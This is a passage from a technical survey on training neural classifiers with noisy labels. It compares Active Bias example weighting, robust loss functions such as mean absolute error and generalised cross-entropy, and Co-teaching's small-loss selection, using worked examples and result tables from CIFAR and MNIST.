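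The variance weights depend on how much the predicted probability varies across epochs, so the averages alone don't determine them. If the network gives the dog a probability of 0.05 in every epoch, the variance is zero. If the probability for the curled-up cat alternates between 0.2 and 0.8, the standard deviation is 0.3, and the cat gets nearly all the weight.

Smoothing makes these effects much milder in practice. Chang and colleagues set ε to the average of the unsmoothed scores, which makes every weight equal to one half plus half the ratio of the example's score to the average. No weight can fall below 0.5, so the rules favour some examples but never exclude any. In the example above, the dog's share becomes 48% under difficulty, 18% under easiness and 24% under closeness.

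### Burn-in

Training starts with burn-in epochs, in which all examples count equally. Chang and colleagues chose the number of burn-in epochs by cross-validation. They used 2 epochs out of 80 for MNIST and 10 out of 30 for CIFAR-10. For CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes with 500 training images each, they used 90 out of 150 for one network and 50 for a deeper one.

Without burn-in, the scores would reflect the network's random starting point. A badly placed initial decision boundary may run close to some outliers, and a rule that favours borderline examples would concentrate on them. The variance also measures uncertainty about a trained network only once the parameters have settled. Early in training, the probabilities change mainly because the network is still learning. For the same reason, the method discards a new probability if it differs from the example's average by more than twice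 the median deviation so far.

### Results with and without flipped labels

The table shows the test errors of the weighted versions at the best epoch, with the noisy MNIST results from the previous section beside those for datasets without added noise.

| Dataset and model | Uniform | Difficulty | Easiness | Variance | Closeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 10% random labels, small convolutional network | 0.81% | 0.92% | 0.72% | 0.61% | 0.63% |
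| MNIST, same network | 0.54% | 0.48% | 0.56% | 0.48% | 0.48% |
| CIFAR-10, logistic regression | 62.48% | 63.10% | 60.88% | 60.61% | 61.02% |
| CIFAR-100, 27-layer residual network | 34.04% | 34.55% | 33.65% | 33.69% | 33.64% |
| CIFAR-100, 63-layer residual network | 30.70% | 31.57% | 29.92% | 30.02% | 30.16% |

On noisy MNIST, training with variance weights produced a quarter fewer errors than uniform training. The difference is only 20 of the 10,000 test images, but each figure averages 20 runs, and the standard errors are 0.01 to 0.02 percentage points. The difference between variance and closeness weights is too small to mean much.

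A rough calculation shows why the rules differ on this dataset. Assume again that 9% of the labels are wrong, 1% for each wrong class. A network that has learned only these frequencies gives the label a probability of 0.91 on a clean image and 0.01 on a flipped one. Flipped images carry 9% of the weight in uniform training. With smoothing, weighting by difficulty would raise their share to about 31%, while weighting by easiness or closeness would lower it to about 5%.

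The closeness score gave the ordinary cat and the mislabelled dog the same weight above, but here it gives clean images more weight than flipped ones. The noise keeps the network from being very sure of clean labels, so their predicted probabilities are nearer to 0.5 than those of flipped labels. The training errors are consistent with this, since they imply that the network memorised about a third of the wrong labels under uniform training and nearly all of them under the difficulty rule.

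Difficulty weights helped on clean MNIST, where the hard examples are mostly unusual digits with correct labels that the network can learn. On CIFAR-10 they hurt logistic regression even without added noise. The model had a training error of about 60% and could not fit most of the images whatever their weights, so giving those images extra weight only distorted its fit to the others.

On CIFAR-100, favouring easy examples worked as well as favouring uncertain ones. The gains were about 0.4 points with 27 layers and 0.5 to 0.8 points with 63, while switching to the deeper network gained 3.3 points. The case for uncertainty weights is that they came close to the best rule in every row of the table, even though they did not always win. Favouring difficult examples and favouring easy ones each did worse than uniform training in at least one row.

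Part of the gain on CIFAR may come from shorter training steps. Difficult examples produce large gradients, so giving them less weight has an effect similar to lowering the learning rate. Chang and colleagues reply that this can't explain the whole improvement, because their schedules already cut the learning rate sharply.

### Sampling, weighting and importance sampling

The same scores can set how often training draws an example instead of how much its loss counts. On average, drawing an example twice as often has the same effect on the parameters as doubling its weight. The two differ in practice because weighting still passes through the whole dataset in every epoch, which gives each example a new probability. Under sampling, an example with a low score can go several epochs without a new probability.

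On noisy MNIST, test error was 0.83% with uniform sampling, 1.00% with sampling by difficulty, 0.69% by easiness, 0.64% by variance and 0.63% by closeness. Across the experiments, Chang and colleagues found that weighting generally worked better than sampling. On clean MNIST, sampling sped up training more, but weighting reached a lower final error.

They also tested importance sampling, which draws difficult examples more often and then corrects for it:

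- probability of drawing example i, proportional to 1 − p̄ᵢ + ε
- weight when drawn, proportional to 1/(1 − p̄ᵢ + ε)

The product of sampling probability and weight is the same for every example. Leaving ε out again, training draws the mislabelled dog 19 times as often as the ordinary cat, but each draw of the dog counts for one nineteenth as much. The average gradient is therefore the same as under uniform sampling, and only its random variation from batch to batch changes.

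On noisy MNIST, importance sampling reached a test error of 0.84%, against 0.83% for uniform sampling and 1.00% for difficulty sampling without the correction. On CIFAR-10, importance sampling reached 62.48%, against 62.49% for uniform sampling. Difficulty sampling thus does worse on noisy data because it permanently changes what the network minimises, not because the network sees flipped examples more often.

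Importance sampling matches uniform sampling on noisy MNIST only at the best epoch. Training error fell to 2.88% under importance sampling and 5.54% under uniform sampling, so importance sampling had memorised about two thirds of the wrong labels, while uniform sampling had memorised less than 40%. Importance sampling also had a higher test error over the last ten epochs, at 1.26% against 1.18%. It probably reached the same minimum faster, and when labels are noisy, a network at that minimum has also fitted the wrong labels.

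### The argument from logistic regression

Chang and colleagues justify their rules by analysing logistic regression with two classes, where pᵢ is the probability that the model gives to the label of example i and xᵢ is the vector of its inputs. After training, the data leave some uncertainty about the parameters, which a covariance matrix S describes approximately:

S⁻¹ = Σᵢ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) xᵢxᵢᵀ + a term from the prior

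The uncertainty about the parameters makes the prediction for each example uncertain too:

Var(pᵢ) ≈ pᵢ²(1 − pᵢ)² · xᵢᵀSxᵢ

The standard deviation of a prediction is therefore the closeness score, pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), times a factor for how unusual the input is. For similar inputs, it is about five times as large at a probability of 0.5 as at 0.95 or 0.05. Variance and closeness weights behave so similarly because they differ only in the factor for unusual inputs.

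By the first formula, examples near the boundary also add the most to S⁻¹, so giving them more weight should reduce the uncertainty about the parameters. With closeness weights and no smoothing or prior, the n predictions have a total variance of about N·d, where N is the average closeness score and d is the number of parameters. Inserting the weights turns S⁻¹ into the sum of pᵢ²(1 − pᵢ)² xᵢxᵢᵀ divided by N. The same sum appears in the total variance, and the two cancel. The average variance is then about N·d/n, so it halves when the dataset doubles.

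The derivation is weak where it treats a larger weight as more information. Choosing a borderline example in active learning adds a new label, but doubling an example's weight in Active Bias only counts the existing label twice. The formula for S nevertheless treats the repeated label as a second observation. If the labels are correct and the model has the right form, standard theory implies that equal weights already give the least uncertain parameters in large datasets. The derivation therefore doesn't explain the gains in the experiments. The lower weight on flipped examples explains the result on noisy MNIST better.

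The analysis also assumes two classes, and a conference reviewer of Chang and colleagues' paper asked what closeness to 0.5 means when there are more. Their formula treats all the other classes as one. With ten classes, a probability of 0.4 for the given label therefore always gets a score of 0.24, whether the other classes have about 0.07 each, so that the prediction clearly matches the given label, or one of them has 0.6, so that it doesn't.

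### When the network memorises quickly

Chang and colleagues acknowledge that if a large network reaches 100% training accuracy within a few epochs, the most uncertain examples are often outliers, and favouring them encourages overfitting.

Suppose the network gives the mislabelled dog a probability of 0.05 for "cat" in ten epochs, then memorises the label and gives 0.95 in the next ten. The average is 0.5, which gives the highest possible closeness score, and the standard deviation is 0.45. A correctly labelled cat that stayed at 0.95 throughout has a standard deviation of zero, so both uncertainty rules favour the flipped example over the clean one. The filter for outlying probabilities would delay this, but it would let the high probabilities through once enough of them had built up.

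One dataset in the text experiments has only 1,000 training questions, to be sorted into six types, and the standard network fitted all of them within a few epochs. So Chang and colleagues halved the network's number of filters and added a penalty on large parameters. With these changes, training with variance weights gave a test error of 17.57%, against 17.79% for uniform training.

For two datasets on finding names in text, Active Bias removed one of the network's four layers and cut the filters from 300 to 100. The smaller networks scored about 1 to 2 points lower on F1, which combines precision and recall. Closeness weights, the better of the two uncertainty rules there, recovered 0.44 points on one dataset and 0.29 on the other. These figures suggest that keeping the larger network and weighting all examples equally would have worked better.

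The burn-in makes the problem worse if the network starts memorising flipped labels before the burn-in ends. Networks memorise these labels sooner under pair noise, as Song, Kim and colleagues (2019) also found in *How does Early Stopping Help Generalization against Label Noise?*, so a burn-in that is safe under symmetric noise may be too long under pair noise. The Active Bias experiments could not reveal this because they added noise only to MNIST, where burn-in lasted two epochs.

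### What later work found about uncertainty

The method depends on the network giving flipped labels a steady, low probability. The reviewer who asked about multiple classes also doubted this, because the probability of a flipped label might fluctuate too. Later experiments support both the assumption and the doubt.

*Dataset Cartography* (2020) recorded the mean and standard deviation of the probability that a large language model assigned to each label during training on text datasets. Examples with a low mean and a low standard deviation were often mislabelled, and examples with a high standard deviation were ambiguous. These results are close to what Chang and colleagues had assumed. Shin and colleagues likewise found variances near zero for flipped examples on CIFAR-100 with 40% symmetric noise.

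*An Empirical Study of Example Forgetting during Deep Neural Network Learning* (2018) counted how often a network forgets an example, meaning that it predicts the example's given label and later stops predicting it. When 20% of the CIFAR-10 labels were changed at random, the network forgot every flipped example at least once, and the examples it forgot most often were flipped ones. It forgot the same images much less often when they had their original labels.

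The two findings probably describe different stages of training. According to *Handling Label Noise via Instance-Level Difficulty Modeling and Dynamic Optimization* (2025), a network at first keeps predicting the true class for easy flipped examples. It can't forget wrong labels it hasn't learned, so the forgetting counts stay at zero until it starts to fit those labels. The paper instead counts how often the prediction differs from the given label, which separates flipped from clean examples even after the network has fitted the noise. Variance lacks this advantage because it is low for flipped examples early on and can be high later, when the wrong labels do most of their damage.

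Active Bias shows modest gains in tests with more label noise than the original 10%. *Mitigating Memorization in Sample Selection for Learning with Noisy Labels* (Kong, Lee and colleagues, 2021) compared it with ordinary training and with Co-teaching, which trains only on low-loss examples. The table gives best-epoch test errors under symmetric noise, averaged over three runs. Tiny ImageNet has 100,000 training images in 200 classes.

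| Dataset | Noise rate | Ordinary training | Active Bias | Co-teaching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0% | 8.6% | 8.5% | 8.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 20% | 13.2% | 12.2% | 11.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 40% | 17.4% | 15.7% | 14.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 60% | 25.7% | 24.2% | 19.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 40% | 43.5% | 42.1% | 37.5% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 40% | 64.6% | 64.1% | 60.9% |

Active Bias beat ordinary training in every row, by 0.1 to 1.7 points, but did worse than Co-teaching wherever there was noise. The smoothing constant may be one reason. It keeps every weight at 0.5 or above, so at 40% noise at least a fifth of the total weight stays on flipped examples, however well the scores separate them from clean ones. Co-teaching can drop flipped examples altogether. Shin and colleagues found that, under asymmetric noise, Active Bias helped some network architectures and hurt others.

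A later paper, *When Do Curricula Work?* (Wu, 2020), tested thousands of training orders. On standard benchmarks, random orders matched or beat easy-first and hard-first ones. Easy-first orders helped when labels were noisy or training time was short, but hard-first orders did not.

Active learning, from which Chang and colleagues took their idea, seems to tolerate noisy labels fairly well. *Hard Cases, Bad Labels* (2026) compared requesting labels for the most uncertain examples with requesting them at random, on three two-class tabular datasets. With clean labels, choosing uncertain examples raised balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on the two classes, by 1.1 to 1.8 points over the learning curve. The average advantage never turned negative at noise rates up to 30%. Making hard examples likelier to get wrong labels shrank the advantage more than random errors did at six of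 eight noise rates on one dataset, but at none on the other two.

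## Loss functions that act as example weights

Active Bias keeps the cross-entropy loss and multiplies it by a weight for each example. Replacing the loss function can have the same effect, because the loss function also determines how strongly each example affects the network's parameters. Ou and Zhang (2023), in *A Curriculum View of Robust Loss Functions*, showed that many losses designed to withstand label noise differ from cross-entropy only in the weight they give each example.

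### One direction, different weights

Write p for the probability that the network gives to an example's label ỹ. Rearranging the softmax formula gives

p = 1/(1 + exp(−Δ)), where Δ = z(ỹ) − log Σₖ≠ỹ exp(z(k))

Δ is the label's score minus a smoothed version of the highest other score, so it is close to the margin that AUM averages over training. As Δ grows, p rises at the rate p(1 − p). For any loss ℓ(p) that depends only on p, the chain rule then gives the slope with respect to the score of class k:

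∂ℓ/∂z(k) = ℓ′(p) · p(1 − p) · ∂Δ/∂z(k)

The last factor is 1 for the label and −p(k)/(1 − p) for every other class. It doesn't depend on the loss, so all these losses push the scores in the same direction. They differ only in the size of the push, which is the weight w(p) = −ℓ′(p) · p(1 − p).

For cross-entropy, ℓ′(p) is −1/p, so the weight is 1 − p. Mean absolute error sums the distances between the predicted probabilities and their targets, which are 1 for the labelled class and 0 for the others. The sum is 2(1 − p). Without the constant factor, the loss is 1 − p, so the weight is p(1 − p). Generalised cross-entropy, (1 − p^q)/q, approaches cross-entropy as q goes to 0 and equals mean absolute error at q = 1. The table uses q = 0.7, a common setting.

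| Loss | Weight | p = 0.05 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 1 − p | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| Generalised cross-entropy, q = 0.7 | p^0.7 (1 − p) | 0.117 | 0.308 | 0.048 |
| Mean absolute error | p(1 − p) | 0.048 | 0.25 | 0.048 |

The three probabilities are those of the mislabelled dog, the curled-up cat and the ordinary cat in the previous section. Under cross-entropy, the dog's gradient with respect to the logit of its labelled class is 19 times as large as the ordinary cat's. Under mean absolute error, the two gradients are equal, and the curled-up cat's is about five times as large as either. Mean absolute error would reduce the weight of a hard but correctly labelled example at p = 0.05 as much as it reduces the dog's.

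### Easiness weighting in another form

Multiplying the cross-entropy gradient weight, 1 − p, by p gives p(1 − p), the weight of mean absolute error. Wang, Hua and colleagues (2019) stated this relation in *Derivative Manipulation for General Example Weighting*. Weighting cross-entropy by p, which favours easy examples, is therefore the same as training with mean absolute error, as long as the weight is the current p and training treats it as a constant. Weighting cross-entropy by threshold closeness, p(1 − p), in the same way gives p(1 − p)², the gradient weight of the loss (1 − p)²/2.

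The easiness rule in Active Bias uses p̄, the average of past values of p, so its weights respond more slowly than those of mean absolute error when the network starts to memorise. Suppose the mislabelled dog has had p = 0.05 for ten epochs and then jumps to 0.5. Its weight under mean absolute error rises about fivefold, to 0.25, which speeds up the memorisation. But p̄ is only 0.09, so easiness weighting without smoothing gives 0.09 × 0.5, or about 0.045.

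Smoothing makes the Active Bias rule milder by adding the average score ā to every p̄, so the total weight is proportional to (ā + p̄)(1 − p). Symmetric cross-entropy, which adds cross-entropy and mean absolute error in fixed proportions, gives the same weight except that it doesn't use past probabilities.

### Why the weights help against noise

Mean absolute error also has a theoretical guarantee, which Lemire Paquin, Chaib-Draa and Giguère (2026), in *Symmetrization of Loss Functions for Robust Training of Neural Networks*, trace to work by Ghosh and colleagues from 2015 and 2017. Summed over all c possible labels, the loss 1 − p(k) is always c − 1, whatever the network predicts. If noise redraws a share r of the labels uniformly from all classes, the average loss on the noisy data is

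(1 − r) × (average loss on clean data) + r(c − 1)/c

The second term is a constant, so the same network minimises the noisy loss and the clean one. Cross-entropy lacks this guarantee because its sum over all labels changes with the prediction. The guarantee covers only the best possible network given unlimited data, not the training that leads to it.

The weights fill part of that gap. In the first section's example, cross-entropy gives the 3,000 clean cats at p = 0.99 a total pull of 30 and the 2,000 flipped ones at p = 0.01 a total pull of 1,980. Mean absolute error leaves the clean cats' pull at about 30 but reduces that of the flipped ones to about 20.

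Ou and Zhang measured the same effect on CIFAR-10 at three rates of symmetric noise. Clean examples had 3.2 to 3.6 times the average weight of flipped ones under mean absolute error, and 0.4 to 0.8 times under cross-entropy. Compared with training on clean labels, test accuracy fell by 2 to 12 points with mean absolute error and by 15 to 51 points with cross-entropy. Each figure is the best of five runs, because a bad random start could ruin a run. Under mean absolute error, Δ for the flipped examples fell during training, so the network moved away from the wrong labels.

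Mean absolute error has less of an advantage over cross-entropy when the noise is asymmetric. In the example used for AUM, with ten classes and 40% symmetric noise, p is 0.6 for clean examples and 0.044 for flipped ones. Flipped examples then carry 61% of the total weight under cross-entropy and 11% under mean absolute error. Under pair noise, p is 0.6 for clean examples and 0.4 for flipped ones, so p(1 − p) is 0.24 for both and mean absolute error gives them the same weight.

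*Robust Losses from Univariate Base Functions for Noisy-Label Learning* (Hu and Ma, 2026) reports that on CIFAR-100 with 40% symmetric noise, generalised cross-entropy reached 57.5% test accuracy, against 40.0% for cross-entropy. With 40% asymmetric noise, generalised cross-entropy scored 41.9% and cross-entropy 41.8%, while the paper's own losses reached 59% to 60%. Those losses depend on the probabilities of the other classes as well as that of the labelled class, so they also change the direction of each example's gradient.

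### Underfitting with many classes

Mean absolute error can fail on clean data. Ou and Zhang trained networks on correct labels and got these accuracies:

| Loss | CIFAR-10, test | CIFAR-100, training | CIFAR-100, test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 92.96% | 99.97% | 71.02% |
| Generalised cross-entropy, q = 0.3 | 92.78% | 99.90% | 70.14% |
| Mean absolute error | 91.93% | 10.32% | 9.85% |

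On CIFAR-100, the network trained with mean absolute error underfit its training set. Its reported accuracy varies. A second table in the same paper gives 3.69%, Wang and colleagues got 8.2%, and Lemire Paquin and colleagues got 16.74%, but every result is far below the accuracy with cross-entropy.

The number of classes explains much of the failure. An untrained network spreads its probability over all the classes, so p starts out small when there are many of them. If the initial scores are independent and normally distributed with variance σ², then on average

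Δ ≈ −log(c − 1) − σ²/2 + (exp(σ²) − 1)/(2(c − 1))

With σ = 1, this gives −2.6 for ten classes and −5.1 for a hundred. The corresponding weights under mean absolute error are about 0.064 and 0.006, so an example initially has about a tenth as much influence on the updates with a hundred classes as with ten. Under cross-entropy, both weights are above 0.9. Ou and Zhang found that over the whole CIFAR-100 run, updates with mean absolute error were on average about 300 times smaller than with cross-entropy, and the learning rate reached zero before the probabilities of the examples' labels had risen much. On WebVision, a dataset of photographs from the web, mean absolute error did no better than guessing with 200 or 400 classes.

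A higher learning rate may not help. The weight peaks at 0.25 when p reaches 0.5, which is about 40 times its starting value on CIFAR-100, so a rate that suits the start of training would probably be far too high later.

Ou and Zhang instead multiplied Δ by τ/|Δ₀| before computing the weight, where Δ₀ is the average Δ of the untrained network and τ is a tunable setting. With τ = 2, the untrained network's weight is about 0.105 regardless of the number of classes. The table shows the effect on CIFAR-100, with cross-entropy results that Ou and Zhang took from an earlier paper.

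| Labels | Cross-entropy | Mean absolute error | Mean absolute error, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 71.3% | 3.7% | 71.0% |
| 40% symmetric noise | 39.9% | 1.3% | 60.6% |
| 80% symmetric noise | 7.6% | 1.0% | 24.4% |
| 40% asymmetric noise | 40.2% | 2.5% | 44.5% |

Ou and Zhang also tried adding a constant to Δ, which gives the same starting weight but worked less well. With τ = 2 on CIFAR-100, the added constant makes the weight peak at about p = 0.04 instead of p = 0.5. Clean examples then lose most of their weight before the network has learned them, and the most weight goes to poorly fitted examples, many of which have flipped labels.

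The rescaled loss has two drawbacks. Ou and Zhang tuned τ separately for each kind and rate of noise, and higher rates generally needed a larger τ. They also found no simple proof that the loss keeps the guarantee for symmetric noise.

Lemire Paquin and colleagues mixed mean absolute error with a loss that is linear in the scores. Both losses have a constant sum over all labels, so the mixture does too. The linear loss has an equally strong gradient with respect to the scores on every example, so training doesn't stall at the start. On clean CIFAR-100, the mixture, called α-MAE, reached 73.96% accuracy, compared with 77.25% for cross-entropy. With 40% symmetric noise, it reached 65.90%, compared with 47.75% for cross-entropy.

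### Learning-rate schedules can reverse the ranking

Bounded weights delay memorisation but may not prevent it. If the 3,000 clean cats in the example reach a probability of 0.999, their total pull under mean absolute error falls to 3, while the pull of the 2,000 flipped ones is still 20, so the wrong labels dominate training again from then on.

Ou and Zhang showed that this happens in practice, though only on MNIST. With a constant learning rate and many more epochs than usual, mean absolute error eventually overfitted the flipped examples, as cross-entropy does. Cross-entropy became robust when they raised or lowered its constant learning rate. A low rate keeps the network from fitting the clean examples so well that they lose their weight, and a high rate adds randomness that hinders memorisation.

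Lemire Paquin and colleagues provide evidence from a harder dataset, CIFAR-100, on which they trained with two learning-rate schedules. The cosine schedule lowers the rate smoothly towards zero over 200 epochs, and the late-drop schedule keeps it constant for 95% of training and then divides it by ten. The table shows test accuracy.

| Loss | 60% symmetric, cosine | 60% symmetric, late drop | 40% asymmetric, cosine | 40% asymmetric, late drop |
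|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 29.0% | 35.6% | 45.5% | 49.1% |
| Generalised cross-entropy | 46.3% | 58.4% | 40.2% | 49.0% |
| α-MAE | 56.4% | 57.7% | 42.0% | 65.0% |

At 40% asymmetric noise, cross-entropy beat α-MAE by 3 points with the cosine schedule but trailed it by 16 with the late drop. At 60% symmetric noise, α-MAE led generalised cross-entropy by 10 points with one schedule and trailed it slightly with the other. These differences between schedules probably arise because the cosine schedule spends many epochs at low learning rates, where networks memorise most easily. On CIFAR-100, Hu and Ma found that the accuracy of generalised cross-entropy rose quickly and then levelled off or fell under several kinds of noise.

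### Choosing the weight directly

If the loss matters only through its weight, one can choose the weight and do without the loss. Wang and colleagues did this in Derivative Manipulation. They rescaled the cross-entropy gradient so that each example's pull is proportional to

w(p) = exp(β p^λ (1 − p))

The weight is highest at p = λ/(λ + 1), so a larger λ shifts the emphasis toward easier examples. β sets how sharp the peak is. With λ = 0.5 and β = 12, the weight is about 100 at its peak (p = 1/3), 13 at p = 0.05 and below 2 at p = 0.95.

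Wang and colleagues trained a 56-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 with symmetric noise. For each λ, they tried four values of β and kept the best. The table gives test accuracy at the end of training.

| Noise rate | Cross-entropy | λ = 0 (hardest) | λ = 0.5 | λ = 1 | λ = 2 (easiest) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 76.8% | 76.4% | 87.8% | 86.7% | 85.5% |
| 40% | 60.9% | 65.6% | 79.9% | 83.3% | 52.7% |
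| 60% | 37.2% | 53.9% | 58.5% | 70.0% | 72.5% |
| 80% | 16.1% | 21.3% | 22.4% | 31.5% | 32.8% |

The best λ was 0 on clean data and rose from 0.5 to 1 to 2 as the noise increased. At 40% noise, the network trained with λ = 1 memorised 7.5% of the flipped labels, compared with 81.1% with cross-entropy, and still fitted 94.8% of the clean labels.

The trend depends on the choice of epoch. At the best epoch, λ = 0.5 gives the highest accuracy at 20%, 40% and 80% noise, and at 80% it reaches 51.6%, compared with 33.0% for λ = 2. Emphasizing easy examples therefore mainly prevents accuracy from falling late in training, and at 80% noise it greatly lowers peak accuracy.

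The trend also fails on CIFAR-100, where λ = 0.5 beat λ = 1 at every rate of symmetric noise. Its lead grew from 2 points at 20% noise to 9 at 60%. Underfitting is a plausible cause, since with a hundred classes a strong preference for easy examples leaves the network few examples to learn from early in training. The method also needs clean data for tuning. In their main CIFAR experiments, Wang and colleagues chose λ and β using 10,000 correctly labelled images, a fifth of the original training set.

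### Losses that back off from suspected errors

The weights described so far are all positive, so even a flipped example with a tiny p pulls the network slightly towards its wrong label. *Hard Samples, Bad Labels* (Pellegrino, Szczecina and Fieguth, 2025) tested two losses that remove or reverse this pull.

Blurry Loss is −p^γ log p, or cross-entropy times p^γ. If training treated the factor p^γ as a constant, the result would be generalised cross-entropy with q = γ. Blurry Loss lets the gradient pass through the factor as well, and the weight becomes

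w(p) = p^γ (1 − p)(1 + γ log p)

The last factor is negative when p is below exp(−1/γ), which is 0.24 for γ = 0.7. Below that point, each step lowers the probability of the given label. The mislabelled dog at p = 0.05 gets a weight of −0.13, as would any clean image with the same p. When Pellegrino and colleagues trained on CIFAR-100 with 40% noise, most of the clean examples also got negative weights, but only in the first epochs. Their network was pretrained on ImageNet, which may have helped it recover.

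Piecewise-zero Loss is cross-entropy when p is above a cut-off c and zero otherwise. Its gradient is the same as that of min(ℓ, −log c), the hidden objective of the simplest form of self-paced learning. The best cut-off for CIFAR-100 with 40% noise was 0.02. An untrained network typically gives each of the 100 classes a lower probability than that, so training from scratch with this loss would hardly begin. The method therefore warms up with one epoch of ordinary cross-entropy. On CIFAR-10, the best c rose from 0.04 at 10% noise to 0.10 at 40%, and the best γ rose from 0.5 to 0.8.

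Pellegrino and colleagues used the trained networks to detect wrong labels and scored the detection by F1. They didn't measure test accuracy on noisy data. On CIFAR-100 with 40% noise, Blurry Loss scored 0.800, Piecewise-zero Loss 0.801, generalised cross-entropy 0.800 and cross-entropy 0.712. The new losses clearly beat cross-entropy but only matched generalised cross-entropy, even though they were reported at the best γ and c for each dataset and noise rate while generalised cross-entropy was left at its recommended setting.

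With AUM detection on CIFAR-100, replacing cross-entropy with Piecewise-zero Loss raised F1 from 0.745 to 0.882 at 10% noise but lowered it from 0.920 to 0.886 at 40%. All the AUM runs used a cut-off of 0.025, which may have been too low for the higher noise rate.

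## Training only on small-loss examples: Co-teaching and its successors

Piecewise-zero Loss drops every example whose label the network gives a probability below a fixed cut-off, so the number of dropped examples changes as the network learns. The small-loss rule instead trains on a set share of the examples, those with the lowest losses, and treats them as correctly labelled. It relies on the network fitting examples with clean labels before those with flipped labels.

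### The Co-teaching algorithm

Co-teaching, which Han and colleagues introduced, trains two networks, f and g, with the same architecture but different random starting parameters. In each epoch T it does the following:

1. Shuffle the training set and draw a batch of 128 examples.
2. Compute the loss of every example in the batch under f, and select the share R(T) with the lowest losses.
3. Select the same share under g, using g's losses.
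4. Update f by one gradient step on the examples that g selected.
5. Update g by one gradient step on the examples that f selected.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 for the remaining batches, then compute R(T) for the next epoch.

The networks exchange only their selections, not parameters or predictions. An example that is not selected in one epoch can be selected in the next.

The share of examples to keep follows the schedule

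R(T) = 1 − τ · min(T/10, 1)

where τ is the noise rate, which Han and colleagues assume to be known. With τ = 0.5, the schedule keeps 122 of the 128 examples at epoch 1, 96 at epoch 5 and 64 from epoch 10 onwards. The selection only has to become strict before memorisation sets in.

On MNIST, it hardly matters exactly how fast the drop rate rises. Han and colleagues replaced T/10 by Tᶜ/Tₖ and tried nine combinations of c and Tₖ. With Tₖ = 10, the schedule reaches its full drop rate at epoch 100 if c = 0.5 and at epoch 4 if c = 2. At 50% symmetric noise, all nine combinations ended between 91.2% and 92.2% test accuracy. At 45% pair noise, eight ended between 87.3% and 88.4%, and the ninth at 75.6%. The ninth reaches the full drop rate at epoch 25, and both faster and slower schedules did well, so its timing doesn't explain the failure. In *Boosting Co-teaching with Compression Regularization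 for Label Noise*, Chen, Shen and colleagues (2021) found it more stable to replace the ramp with two stages, training two regularised networks to convergence and then fine-tuning them by Co-teaching at a fixed drop rate.

Keeping the same number of examples from every batch lets in some flipped ones, because batches differ in how many they contain. At 50% noise, a batch of 128 has 64 clean examples on average, with a standard deviation of about 5.7. If a batch has only 58 clean examples, keeping 64 means training on at least 6 flipped ones. Averaged over batches, about 3.5% of the selected labels would be wrong even if every flipped example had a higher loss than every clean one.

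### Why a single network confirms its own mistakes

Suppose network A, because of its starting parameters, gives the mislabelled dog a probability of 0.4 for "cat", while network B gives it 0.05. The dog's loss is 0.9 under A and 3.0 under B. If A trains on its own selection, it will probably include the dog. The training step raises the dog's probability for "cat", and the lower loss makes A more likely to select it again. Conversely, A leaves out a hard clean example, so that example's loss stays high and A is likely to leave it out again.

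Under Co-teaching, B trains on the examples A selects. Training on the dog raises B's probability for "cat" slightly above 0.05, but its loss is still too high for B to select the dog, so A never trains on it. Han and colleagues argue more generally that the two networks filter different errors, so each weakens the mistakes it receives from the other.

The argument depends on the networks making different mistakes. If the dog looks like a cat, both networks may give it 0.4 and pass it to each other, so the error still returns to its source, only one step later. Two networks that train on mostly the same examples also tend to become more alike, so they can correct fewer of each other's mistakes. Co-teaching+, a 2019 successor, therefore trains only on examples about which the two networks disagree.

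Han and colleagues compared Co-teaching with two earlier selection methods, including *MentorNet* (2017), which proposed training an extra network to learn from data which examples the main network should train on. Without clean validation data, MentorNet has to use a predefined curriculum. The comparison used a version based on self-paced learning, which applies the small-loss rule with one network, so it shows what Co-teaching's second network adds.

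*Decoupling "when to update" from "how to update"* (Malach and Shalev-Shwartz, 2017) trains two networks and updates both only on examples for which their predictions differ. It chooses these examples without using the loss or the label. The method aims to avoid the late stage of ordinary training, in which most updates come from flipped examples. As the networks improve, they disagree less often, so the updates gradually stop.

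Selecting examples by disagreement doesn't filter out flipped labels, though. If flips are independent of the image, the examples on which the networks disagree have the same share of wrong labels as the rest of the data. Malach and Shalev-Shwartz describe this constant share as an advantage over ordinary training, where the effect of the noise grows over time.

They also proved a result for perceptrons, which are simple linear classifiers, on two classes that a line or plane can separate. If each label flips with probability μ, the expected number of updates is at most

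3(4K + 1)‖w\*‖² / (1 − 2μ)²

where w\* is a separating weight vector and K is the length of the longer starting vector. At μ = 0.4, the noise multiplies the bound by 25. The theorem limits how long training goes on, but not how good the result is. Two identical perceptrons would never update at all. For some data, two randomly initialised ones are very likely to end with an error of at least 1/8 even when every label is correct. Malach and Shalev-Shwartz found that a few ordinary training steps at the start help a lot on such data.

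### What the second network adds

The table gives Han and colleagues' test accuracies, averaged over the last ten epochs. The transition-matrix correction first trains an ordinary network to estimate a matrix of how often each class flips to each other class. It then passes a second network's predictions through this matrix before comparing them with the given labels.

| Dataset and noise | Ordinary training | Matrix correction | Decoupling | MentorNet | Co-teaching |
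|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 45% pair | 56.5% | 0.2% | 58.0% | 80.9% | 87.6% |
| MNIST, 50% symmetric | 66.1% | 79.6% | 81.2% | 90.1% | 91.3% |
| MNIST, 20% symmetric | 94.1% | 98.8% | 95.7% | 96.7% | 97.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 45% pair | 49.5% | 6.6% | 48.8% | 58.1% | 72.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 50% symmetric | 48.9% | 59.8% | 51.5% | 71.1% | 74.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 20% symmetric | 76.3% | 84.6% | 80.4% | 80.8% | 82.3% |
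| CIFAR-100, 45% pair | 32.0% | 1.6% | 26.1% | 31.6% | 34.8% |
| CIFAR-100, 50% symmetric | 25.2% | 41.0% | 25.8% | 39.0% | 41.4% |
| CIFAR-100, 20% symmetric | 47.6% | 61.9% | 44.5% | 52.1% | 54.2% |

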